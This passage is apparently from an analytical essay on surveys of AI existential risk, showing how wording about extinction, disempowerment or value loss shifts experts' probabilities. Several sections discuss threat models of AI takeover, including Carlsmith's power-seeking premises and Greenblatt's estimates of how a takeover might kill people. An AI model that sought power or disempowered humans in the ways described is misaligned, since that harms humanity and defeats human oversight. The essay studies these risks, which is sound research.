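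The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, with a second cluster at 50% and above. Nine people answered 70% or more.

The question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic that wiped out humanity would also count. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and said most of their probability came from knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war. Most people at this event probably had AI in mind, but the 25% isn't strictly a probability of disaster from AI.

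For the same reason, the right 2008 figure to compare it with is the 19% for extinction from any cause, not the 5% for superintelligent AI. On that comparison, the median rose only 6 points in 18 years, although the later question also included disempowerment. The respondents were different people, so this doesn't show that specialists' concern stayed about the same.

### What respondents took disempowerment to mean

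The summit question is not about how good the future would be, but several respondents considered this anyway, in ways that would change their answers.

One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad or empty of value. This respondent seems to have taken the question literally. If so, their answer includes some futures they might be content with.

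Another respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if the preferences people would have after reflection still had a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". A third counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. This respondent wouldn't count a future in which people deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many of those values, even if AI systems made the decisions.

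The second and third respondents thus left out benevolent rule by AI, which the first seems to have counted. This difference could have a large effect on the answers, as the invented probabilities below illustrate. The last column assumes that the value-loss question covers losses from any cause.

| Future | Probability | Disempowerment, read literally | Disempowerment, if values must be lost | Value-loss wording |
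|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction with no successors | 8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans lose control and few of their values survive | 12% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans lose control but their values survive | 15% | Yes | No | No |
| Humans keep control but lose most of the possible value | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| **Answer** | | **35%** | **20%** | **30%** |

A respondent could answer the summit question with 35% or 20% without changing their beliefs, depending on what they take "disempowerment" to mean. Their answer to a question about value loss would fall between the two. If they count only disempowerment that destroys human values, their value-loss answer must be at least as high as their summit answer, provided that both questions allow the same causes and have the same deadline.

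Not everyone drew these distinctions. One respondent, who commented only on control, expected competition between companies and countries to lead to superintelligence, and couldn't see how humans would stay in charge of something so much more capable. Another thought ceding control to AI would probably go badly whatever alignment methods people used. This person considered benevolent rule by AI unlikely, so their choice of reading would make little difference.

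The respondent who worried about nuclear war also found permanent disempowerment hard to define, and asked how much control most of us have over our time even today. If ordinary people already have little power, it's unclear how much more they would have to lose for a future to count as disempowerment.

The organisers chose which comments to print, so six comments can't show how many of the 59 respondents had thought about values. But they do show that some respondents considered value even when asked about extinction or disempowerment. These respondents excluded some futures because of value, which lowered their estimates, whereas some of Bensinger's respondents in 2021 raised theirs by including futures that were merely disappointing.

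Other answers in the same survey suggest that attendees also cared about losses under human control. The organisers asked whether the community should put more or less effort into each of several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). "AI-enabled human takeover", such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Work on "better futures", which aims to improve the future beyond ensuring that humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. These scores don't measure how likely attendees thought each outcome was, and one respondent said they had mainly picked the issues they thought were most neglected. Still, the scores show concern about permanent dictatorship, which the organisers' risk question may or may not cover.

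The organisers didn't ask about extinction separately. A few specialists have given their own figures in public, and these vary about as much as the survey answers do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. (The newspaper's summary changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would cut the time available by more than half.)

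SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes video interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. Interviewers from the nonprofit Palisade Research found people through their own contacts and acknowledged that the group wasn't representative. In comments under the summit results, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt treated extinction as only one possible consequence of a takeover.

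### Who was at the summit?

The first objection posted under the results on the Effective Altruism Forum was about the sample. The commenter argued that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for sharing the outlook of a particular social and professional circle. The commenter associated that outlook with effective altruism, Constellation (an AI safety research centre in Berkeley) and Trajan House (an Oxford office building where several effective altruist organisations work), and guessed that the circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

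The commenter also objected that the organisers invited people who shared certain ideas, recommended memos by central figures who promoted those ideas, polled the attendees, and then presented the results as what leaders and key thinkers in the field believed. The commenter thought this mostly amplified existing voices.

The organiser who ran the survey agreed that the point about shared views was fair for an event focused on existential risk. They also accepted that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had emphasised AI-enabled human takeover, and that some people had answered after reading them. But they doubted that the influence was strong. They thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. The organisers had also begun ranking memos by attendees' votes soon after the memo platform opened, and some that they had highlighted at the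 start turned out to be less popular. The organiser said they had mainly learned from the survey how widely attendees disagreed.

The memos are more likely to have affected the answers about resources than the probabilities respondents gave for extinction or disempowerment. The memos might have reminded some respondents to count dictatorships as disempowerment, but no one mentions doing so in the printed comments.

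An event can change the answers of a receptive audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares of MIRI wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. They weren't specialists, though, and people who have worked on the subject for years are presumably less likely to change their answers after one event.

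The choice of invitees is a more serious problem for the 25% figure, but it's hard to say whether it made the number too high or too low. Another commenter listed five groups with distinct views, including MIRI, the Pause AI movement, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic, and an attendee replied that about two and a half of them were decently represented. People from MIRI and Pause AI would probably have raised the average, and academics might well have lowered it. If the summit did represent 30% of the field and the other 70% averaged 20%, the overall mean would be 24%. If the other 70% averaged 50%, it would be 45%.

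The same commenter thought the gathering was too large for its average to represent leaders in the field, because the attendees varied widely in influence. They would rather have known whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each group. The organisers also warned that people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it deserves attention, so the figures are higher than they would be for experts in general.

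### Why the 2026 figures look like those from 2021

The 2026 median is exactly halfway between the medians for Q1 and Q2, and the mean is between the two means.

| Survey | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference | Extinction | Superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% | – |
| 2008 conference | Extinction | Any | 2100 | 19% | – |
| 2020 existential-catastrophe survey | Existential catastrophe | AI | None | 10% | 23% |
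| 2021, Q1 | Drastic loss of value | Too little technical safety research | None | 20% | 30% |
| 2021, Q2 | Drastic loss of value | AI not doing what deployers intended | None | 30% | 40% |
| Conjecture, first question | Extinction or disempowerment | Inability to control AI | None | 70% | 59% |
| Conjecture, second question | Extinction or disempowerment | AI | None | 80% | 71% |
| 2026 summit survey | Extinction or disempowerment | Any | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

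The 2026 answers have a standard deviation of 24 points, so chance would typically put their mean off by about 3 points. The means for Q2 and the summit question differ by roughly 5 or 6 points, which would not be unusual given chance variation in both the 2021 and 2026 answers. The spread is similar too, with about a quarter of the 2026 respondents answering 50% or more, compared with 11 of 43 for Q1. In 2020, at least half of the respondents answered 10% or less, whereas three quarters of the 2026 respondents answered about 14% or more.

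So value-loss wording doesn't always get higher numbers than other wordings. Comparing only the 2020 and 2021 surveys would suggest that it triples the median, while comparing 2021 with Conjecture's survey would suggest that it halves the median. The 2021 and 2026 results are close, but the wording may still have an effect, because the two surveys also differ in ways that could offset one another.

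The 2100 deadline should lower the 2026 figure, though probably not by much. Attendees also estimated the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of having been developed. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median estimate was 2033 and the latest was 2045, so even the latest leaves 55 years for something to go wrong before 2100. The lack of a named cause should raise the figure, because respondents could include disasters that neither Q1 nor Q2 covers.

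Five years of progress in AI may also have made people more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in 2026 the median expert on a broader panel gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, where a catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years. Specialists who came to expect faster progress after 2021 could have raised their estimates for that reason alone. In that case, they would have given the summit question less than 25% in 2021 and might have given clearly higher answers to Bensinger's wording.

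However, within the summit group, the link between expecting AGI early and giving a high risk estimate was weak. The correlation between expected date and risk estimate was −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. People who expected AGI one standard deviation earlier than average tended to give risk estimates about 6 points higher. This compares different people, so it doesn't show how much any of them changed their minds after 2021.

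Answers differ most by who was asked. In December 2024, AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers in general, asked about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. According to SMARTmania, the 1,489 answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. Only the most worried quarter of these researchers gave an answer as high as the summit's median of 25%.

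*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar divide without asking for probabilities. Asked whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had come through the same fellowship.

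Other recent surveys asked about much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, but a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic.

The median answers about extinction or disempowerment were 10% in the AI Impacts survey, 70% to 80% in the Conjecture survey, and 25% in the summit survey. Because groups differ this much, we can't infer the effect of the wording from the 5-point difference between the summit median and the medians for Q1 and Q2.

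## How far do answers move when the same people, or comparable groups, get different wordings?

When two surveys use different questions and different respondents, their averages can differ because of either. Someone who answers several questions brings the same knowledge, values and general pessimism to all of them, so the differences between their answers come mostly from the questions. Comparing each person's own answers is therefore very useful when specialists disagree as widely as they did in the 2021 value-loss survey.

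However, people who see several outcomes side by side will notice how they differ, and may adjust their numbers until they fit together. Their answers show how likely they think each outcome is, but not what they would have written if they had read only one of the questions, in a hurry. Randomly assigning each respondent one wording avoids this problem, because the groups then differ only by chance and nobody can adjust one answer to match another. No published experiment of this kind seems to have given AI safety specialists a value-loss wording, so most of the evidence comes from specialists who published several numbers at once.

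A formula shows what to look for in those numbers. Let D mean that humanity dies out or permanently loses control, and let V mean that the future is worth drastically less than it could have been. Then

P(V) = P(D) × P(V given D) + P(V without D).

Someone who thinks that losing control would always ruin the future, and that nothing else short of extinction would, should give the same answer to both wordings. People who hope that AI systems might run the world well should give a lower probability that the future is ruined if humans lose control. People who fear that humans might ruin the future while still in charge should give a higher probability that it is ruined even if humans keep control.

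### Christiano's list

In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who had commented on Bensinger's draft questions, published his probabilities for several bad outcomes. He had seen people misinterpret a few numbers he quoted on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| – systems that humans built | 15% |
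| – systems that earlier AI systems built | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass deaths without a takeover, and 15% for other irreversible mistakes during a period of very fast technological change. Christiano's examples of such mistakes were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Of his figures, the 46% comes closest to answering a question worded in terms of value loss, although he didn't specify a loss threshold either.

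It is more than twice his figure for takeover, and more than twice his figure for most humans dying. But a question about extinction or disempowerment covers both outcomes, so his answer to it would have been about 31% (22% plus 9%), or a little less, since "most humans die" only means that more than half do. The two wordings would then differ by about 15 points, a factor of 1.5. The difference comes from futures that people ruin without dying out or losing control to AI.

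Christiano counted every takeover toward the 46%, even though he wrote that a takeover might kill nobody and might not lead to an objectively terrible future. This is partly because he called an outcome a takeover only if people had failed to build AI systems that shared their values or cared a lot about helping them. That definition excludes most cases of benevolent rule by AI.

One reader had thought Christiano's figure for an irreversibly worse future was closer to 20% than to 50%. The reader's own was 80% to 90%, so the two disagreed less than the reader had believed. The reader also asked what to call this kind of risk, since Christiano wouldn't describe most of the 46% as coming "from AI". *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an introductory article, misquotes the 46% as 55%, which is what you get by adding the 9% twice.

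Christiano warned that his numbers were very rough, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The order of his figures is more reliable than their size, because the 46% includes every outcome counted in the 22% and so has to be higher.

His answers moved more when the assumptions changed than when the outcome did. He put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans built at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid one. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, which made the 50% seriously ambiguous.

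### Two people can agree about extinction and disagree about doom

A commenter replied to Christiano with similar estimates of 24% for takeover and 31% for doom of any kind. They were more sceptical than he was that anything other than a takeover would ruin the future, because they thought the world was very robust. They also expected many people to live reasonable lives after about half of takeovers, so they put the chance of everyone dying at 15% to 20%.

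Another commenter gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. They contrasted this with the view of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who they said had given 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050.

| Person | Doom of any kind | Death of most or all humans | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 46% | 20% (most humans, within 10 years of powerful AI) | 43% |
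| First commenter | 31% | 15–20% (everyone) | 48–65% |
| Second commenter | 60% | 10% (everyone, by 2050) | 17% |
| Buterin, as reported | 12% | at least 9% (everyone, by 2050) | at least 75% |

Buterin and the second commenter would seem to agree almost exactly in a survey that asked only about extinction by 2050, but their answers would differ by a factor of five in one that asked about doom. The 2050 deadline explains some of this difference, since the second commenter may expect humanity to die out later. But no single conversion factor could turn extinction answers into doom answers for everyone in the table.

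### How likely is extinction after a takeover?

Commenting on the 2026 summit survey, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He said he mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen to people afterwards. Greenblatt thought a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Together these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover (35% × 25%).

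The 9% includes extinctions that happen after the next ten years, because Greenblatt counted any extinction that a takeover caused within the following 300 years. He expected most deaths to come within a few years, but thought the last people might survive much longer. He also expected a takeover to kill about half of everyone alive, on average. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% chance that a takeover begins in the next ten years gives an expected death toll of about 18% of people.

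Greenblatt explained his estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumed that AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion (for example, by boiling the oceans). But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a year and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use. Even a slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough for them to keep people alive.

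He thought there was perhaps an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight reason to spare people, either because they cared about people a little or because others who cared, such as aliens, might offer them something in return. He gave about a 20% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough, for instance because rival AI systems were racing to expand and couldn't coordinate. That left roughly a 70% chance that people would survive the expansion thanks to a slight preference alone. After allowing for AI systems that cared more than slightly and for ones that didn't want to expand quickly, he put the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He added about 4% for AI systems that actively wanted to kill people and about 5% for the struggle for power itself.

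A reader accepted most of the argument but thought there was at most a 10% to 15% chance that the AI systems would care even a little. If systems that don't care kill everyone, as Greenblatt assumed, at least 85% of takeovers would end in extinction. A 35% chance of takeover would then mean at least about a 30% chance of extinction, and it would hardly matter whether a survey asked about takeover or extinction.

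Greenblatt thought that people who survived a takeover would still be disempowered, and that the future would probably be much less good than it could have been. Someone with his views should therefore give a probability of value loss close to their probability of takeover, and up to four times their probability of extinction.

### Would losing control ruin the future?

The final version of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) broke its argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

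| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could do with power | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
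| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the first five premises multiply to 5.4%, and the sixth reduces this to 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%. His answer would therefore have been almost the same whether the question was about disempowerment by misaligned AI or about the existential catastrophe that would follow. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

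Carlsmith's sixth premise is P(V given D) for one kind of disempowerment, in which AI systems escape our control and impose it on us. His 95% doesn't cover a future in which people willingly hand power to AI, and he did not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power.

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their probabilities. These are the ones who gave a usable figure for the sixth premise:

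| Reviewer | Sixth premise | All six premises |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 98% | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | 98% | 9% |
| David Thorstad | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Eli Lifland | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 90% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 80% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 50% | 0.5% |

The table leaves out three other people. Nate Soares and David Wallace gave no separate figure for this premise. An anonymous computer scientist answered far below 0.1%, but may have misunderstood the premise.

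The median of the nine is 90%. Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's estimates of the overall risk differed by a factor of about three million, but they gave the same answer to the sixth premise. So reviewers can be extremely confident that humanity will keep control and still agree that losing it would be a catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner was the least sure of the sixth premise, which he named as one of his two main disagreements with the report in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). He thought AI systems that nobody had managed to correct would probably have only subtly wrong values, and might even have better values than ours. Tarsney found it plausible that people would have been right to give the systems power.

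In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith described a world of powerful AI systems that feel nothing, each trying to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. They keep one another in check, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. He expected the result to be bad by human standards. Whether losing control of AI would ruin the future depends partly on whether misaligned systems would have goals like these or goals much closer to ours.

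### The superforecasters were less sure

In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six premises to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Their median for the sixth premise was 76.5%, but it was 20% among the ten who were also AI experts and about 97% among the ten others who gave a single figure.

Some of the low answers look like misreadings. Experts were asked how likely the sixth premise was if the other five were true, so the probability of all six can't be higher than that answer. One expert gave the sixth premise 10% but gave all six together 15%. Another gave the fifth premise 5% and the sixth 6%, which allows at most 0.3% for all six, but answered 5%. Both may have estimated the chance of a catastrophe without first assuming that humanity had lost control.

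The group then discussed the questions, and other superforecasters joined. By May 2023 the median for the sixth premise had dropped to 40%. Because the membership had changed, we can't tell how much of the drop came from people changing their minds. If the 40% is what they meant, this group thought disempowerment would have a less than even chance of being an existential catastrophe.

When asked a more direct question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so the combined figure is about 2.4%, compared with their answer of 1% for the six premises. Much of the difference could come from the direct question's deadline, which was 130 years later.

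Breaking a question into steps can lower the answer even when the outcome being estimated is the same. Garfinkel's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.4%, but he would have predicted a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall estimate. Kokotajlo and Soares both worried that a long chain of premises makes the final probability too small. Garfinkel's two figures differ by a factor of about five, more than the threefold gap between the medians of the 2020 and 2021 surveys.

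Lifland's answer moved less when the named cause changed. He gave 30% to Carlsmith's argument and 35% to 40% to an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

### Random assignment among machine learning researchers

The best-known survey to vary its wording at random is one that AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. It covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues and did not focus on AI safety specialists. Respondents estimated how likely the long-run effects of advanced AI were to be extremely good, extremely bad or something in between, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Random subsets also got one of several questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

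The median was 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and 5% or 10% for extinction or disempowerment, depending on the wording. The 10% came from a version that covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. The version covering extinction or disempowerment from AI in general got 5%, although that outcome includes the narrower one and so can't be less likely. Either naming a concrete cause made the disaster seem more likely, or the difference was due to chance. Medians can exaggerate such effects, because many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a few different answers can move the median from one to the other.

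AI Impacts did not ask about value loss, and asking about "extremely bad" outcomes is not a substitute. A researcher who expects a pleasant future that achieves a thousandth of what was possible might reasonably call it good. The results suggest that these researchers considered extinction, disempowerment and extremely bad outcomes similarly likely. They don't show how often the researchers would have said that the future will fall drastically short of what was possible.

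### What do people count as "doom"?

In a quick poll about AGI on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025, readers chose the mildest scenario they would still consider doom. The options ranged from catastrophic suffering to a future in which everyone becomes much better off but inequality grows. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

The disempowerment scenarios on the list were fairly pleasant. In one, AGI takes control without bloodshed and stops people from settling space, with a light touch, while human welfare rises rapidly. This is close to the case of a flourishing Earth that never expands, with AI in charge. One commenter called it doom because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future, but most people who replied did not.

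The polls also asked for probabilities, assuming that someone builds AGI. The median was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life, based on 12 answers, and 15% for disempowerment without such a catastrophe. The pollster also gave 15% as the median for doom, because the typical reader had not counted disempowerment as doom. A reader who gave both medians and did count disempowerment would have put doom at 30%.

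The definition mattered much more for one participant, who gave 15% for catastrophe and 60% for disempowerment. Their probability of doom is 15% or 75%, depending on whether doom includes disempowerment. Another reader argued that the milder scenarios are unrealistic because people who are powerless and in the way end up dead. Redefining doom would barely change this person's answer.

These were small polls of people who saw a forum post and chose to answer. Only five to seven people answered each of the last three questions. The results show that readers of the same forum mean different things by "doom", but far too few people answered to estimate how common each meaning is among specialists.

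### How much difference should the wording make?

Each ratio in the table compares two probabilities from the same person or group.

| Comparison | Whose figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover ÷ extinction | Shlegeris, with Greenblatt's estimate | 4 |
| Irreversibly worse future ÷ most humans dying | Christiano | 2.3 |
| Irreversibly worse future ÷ takeover or mass death | Christiano | 1.5 |
| Existential catastrophe through disempowerment ÷ disempowerment | Carlsmith's reviewers (median) | 0.9 |
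| The same | Superforecasters, May 2023 | 0.4 |

Asking about value loss instead of extinction could plausibly double or quadruple the answers of specialists who think people could survive a takeover. The change should matter much less if the original question already covers disempowerment. In that case, Christiano's figures imply an increase of about half. The reviewers' figures suggest a slight decrease, but they leave out futures that people ruin while still in control. Including those futures would raise the value-loss answer relative to the disempowerment answer for anyone who considers such futures a real possibility.

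Read literally, Bensinger's Q2 also leaves out most of those futures. Of Christiano's 46%, only the 22% for takeover clearly counts under Q2, so he would probably have answered it with about 22%. He would probably have given about 31% to a question about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, and might have given as much as 46% to the broader 2020 question about existential catastrophe. If other specialists thought as he did, the range of outcomes each question covered can't explain why the 2020 answers were lower.
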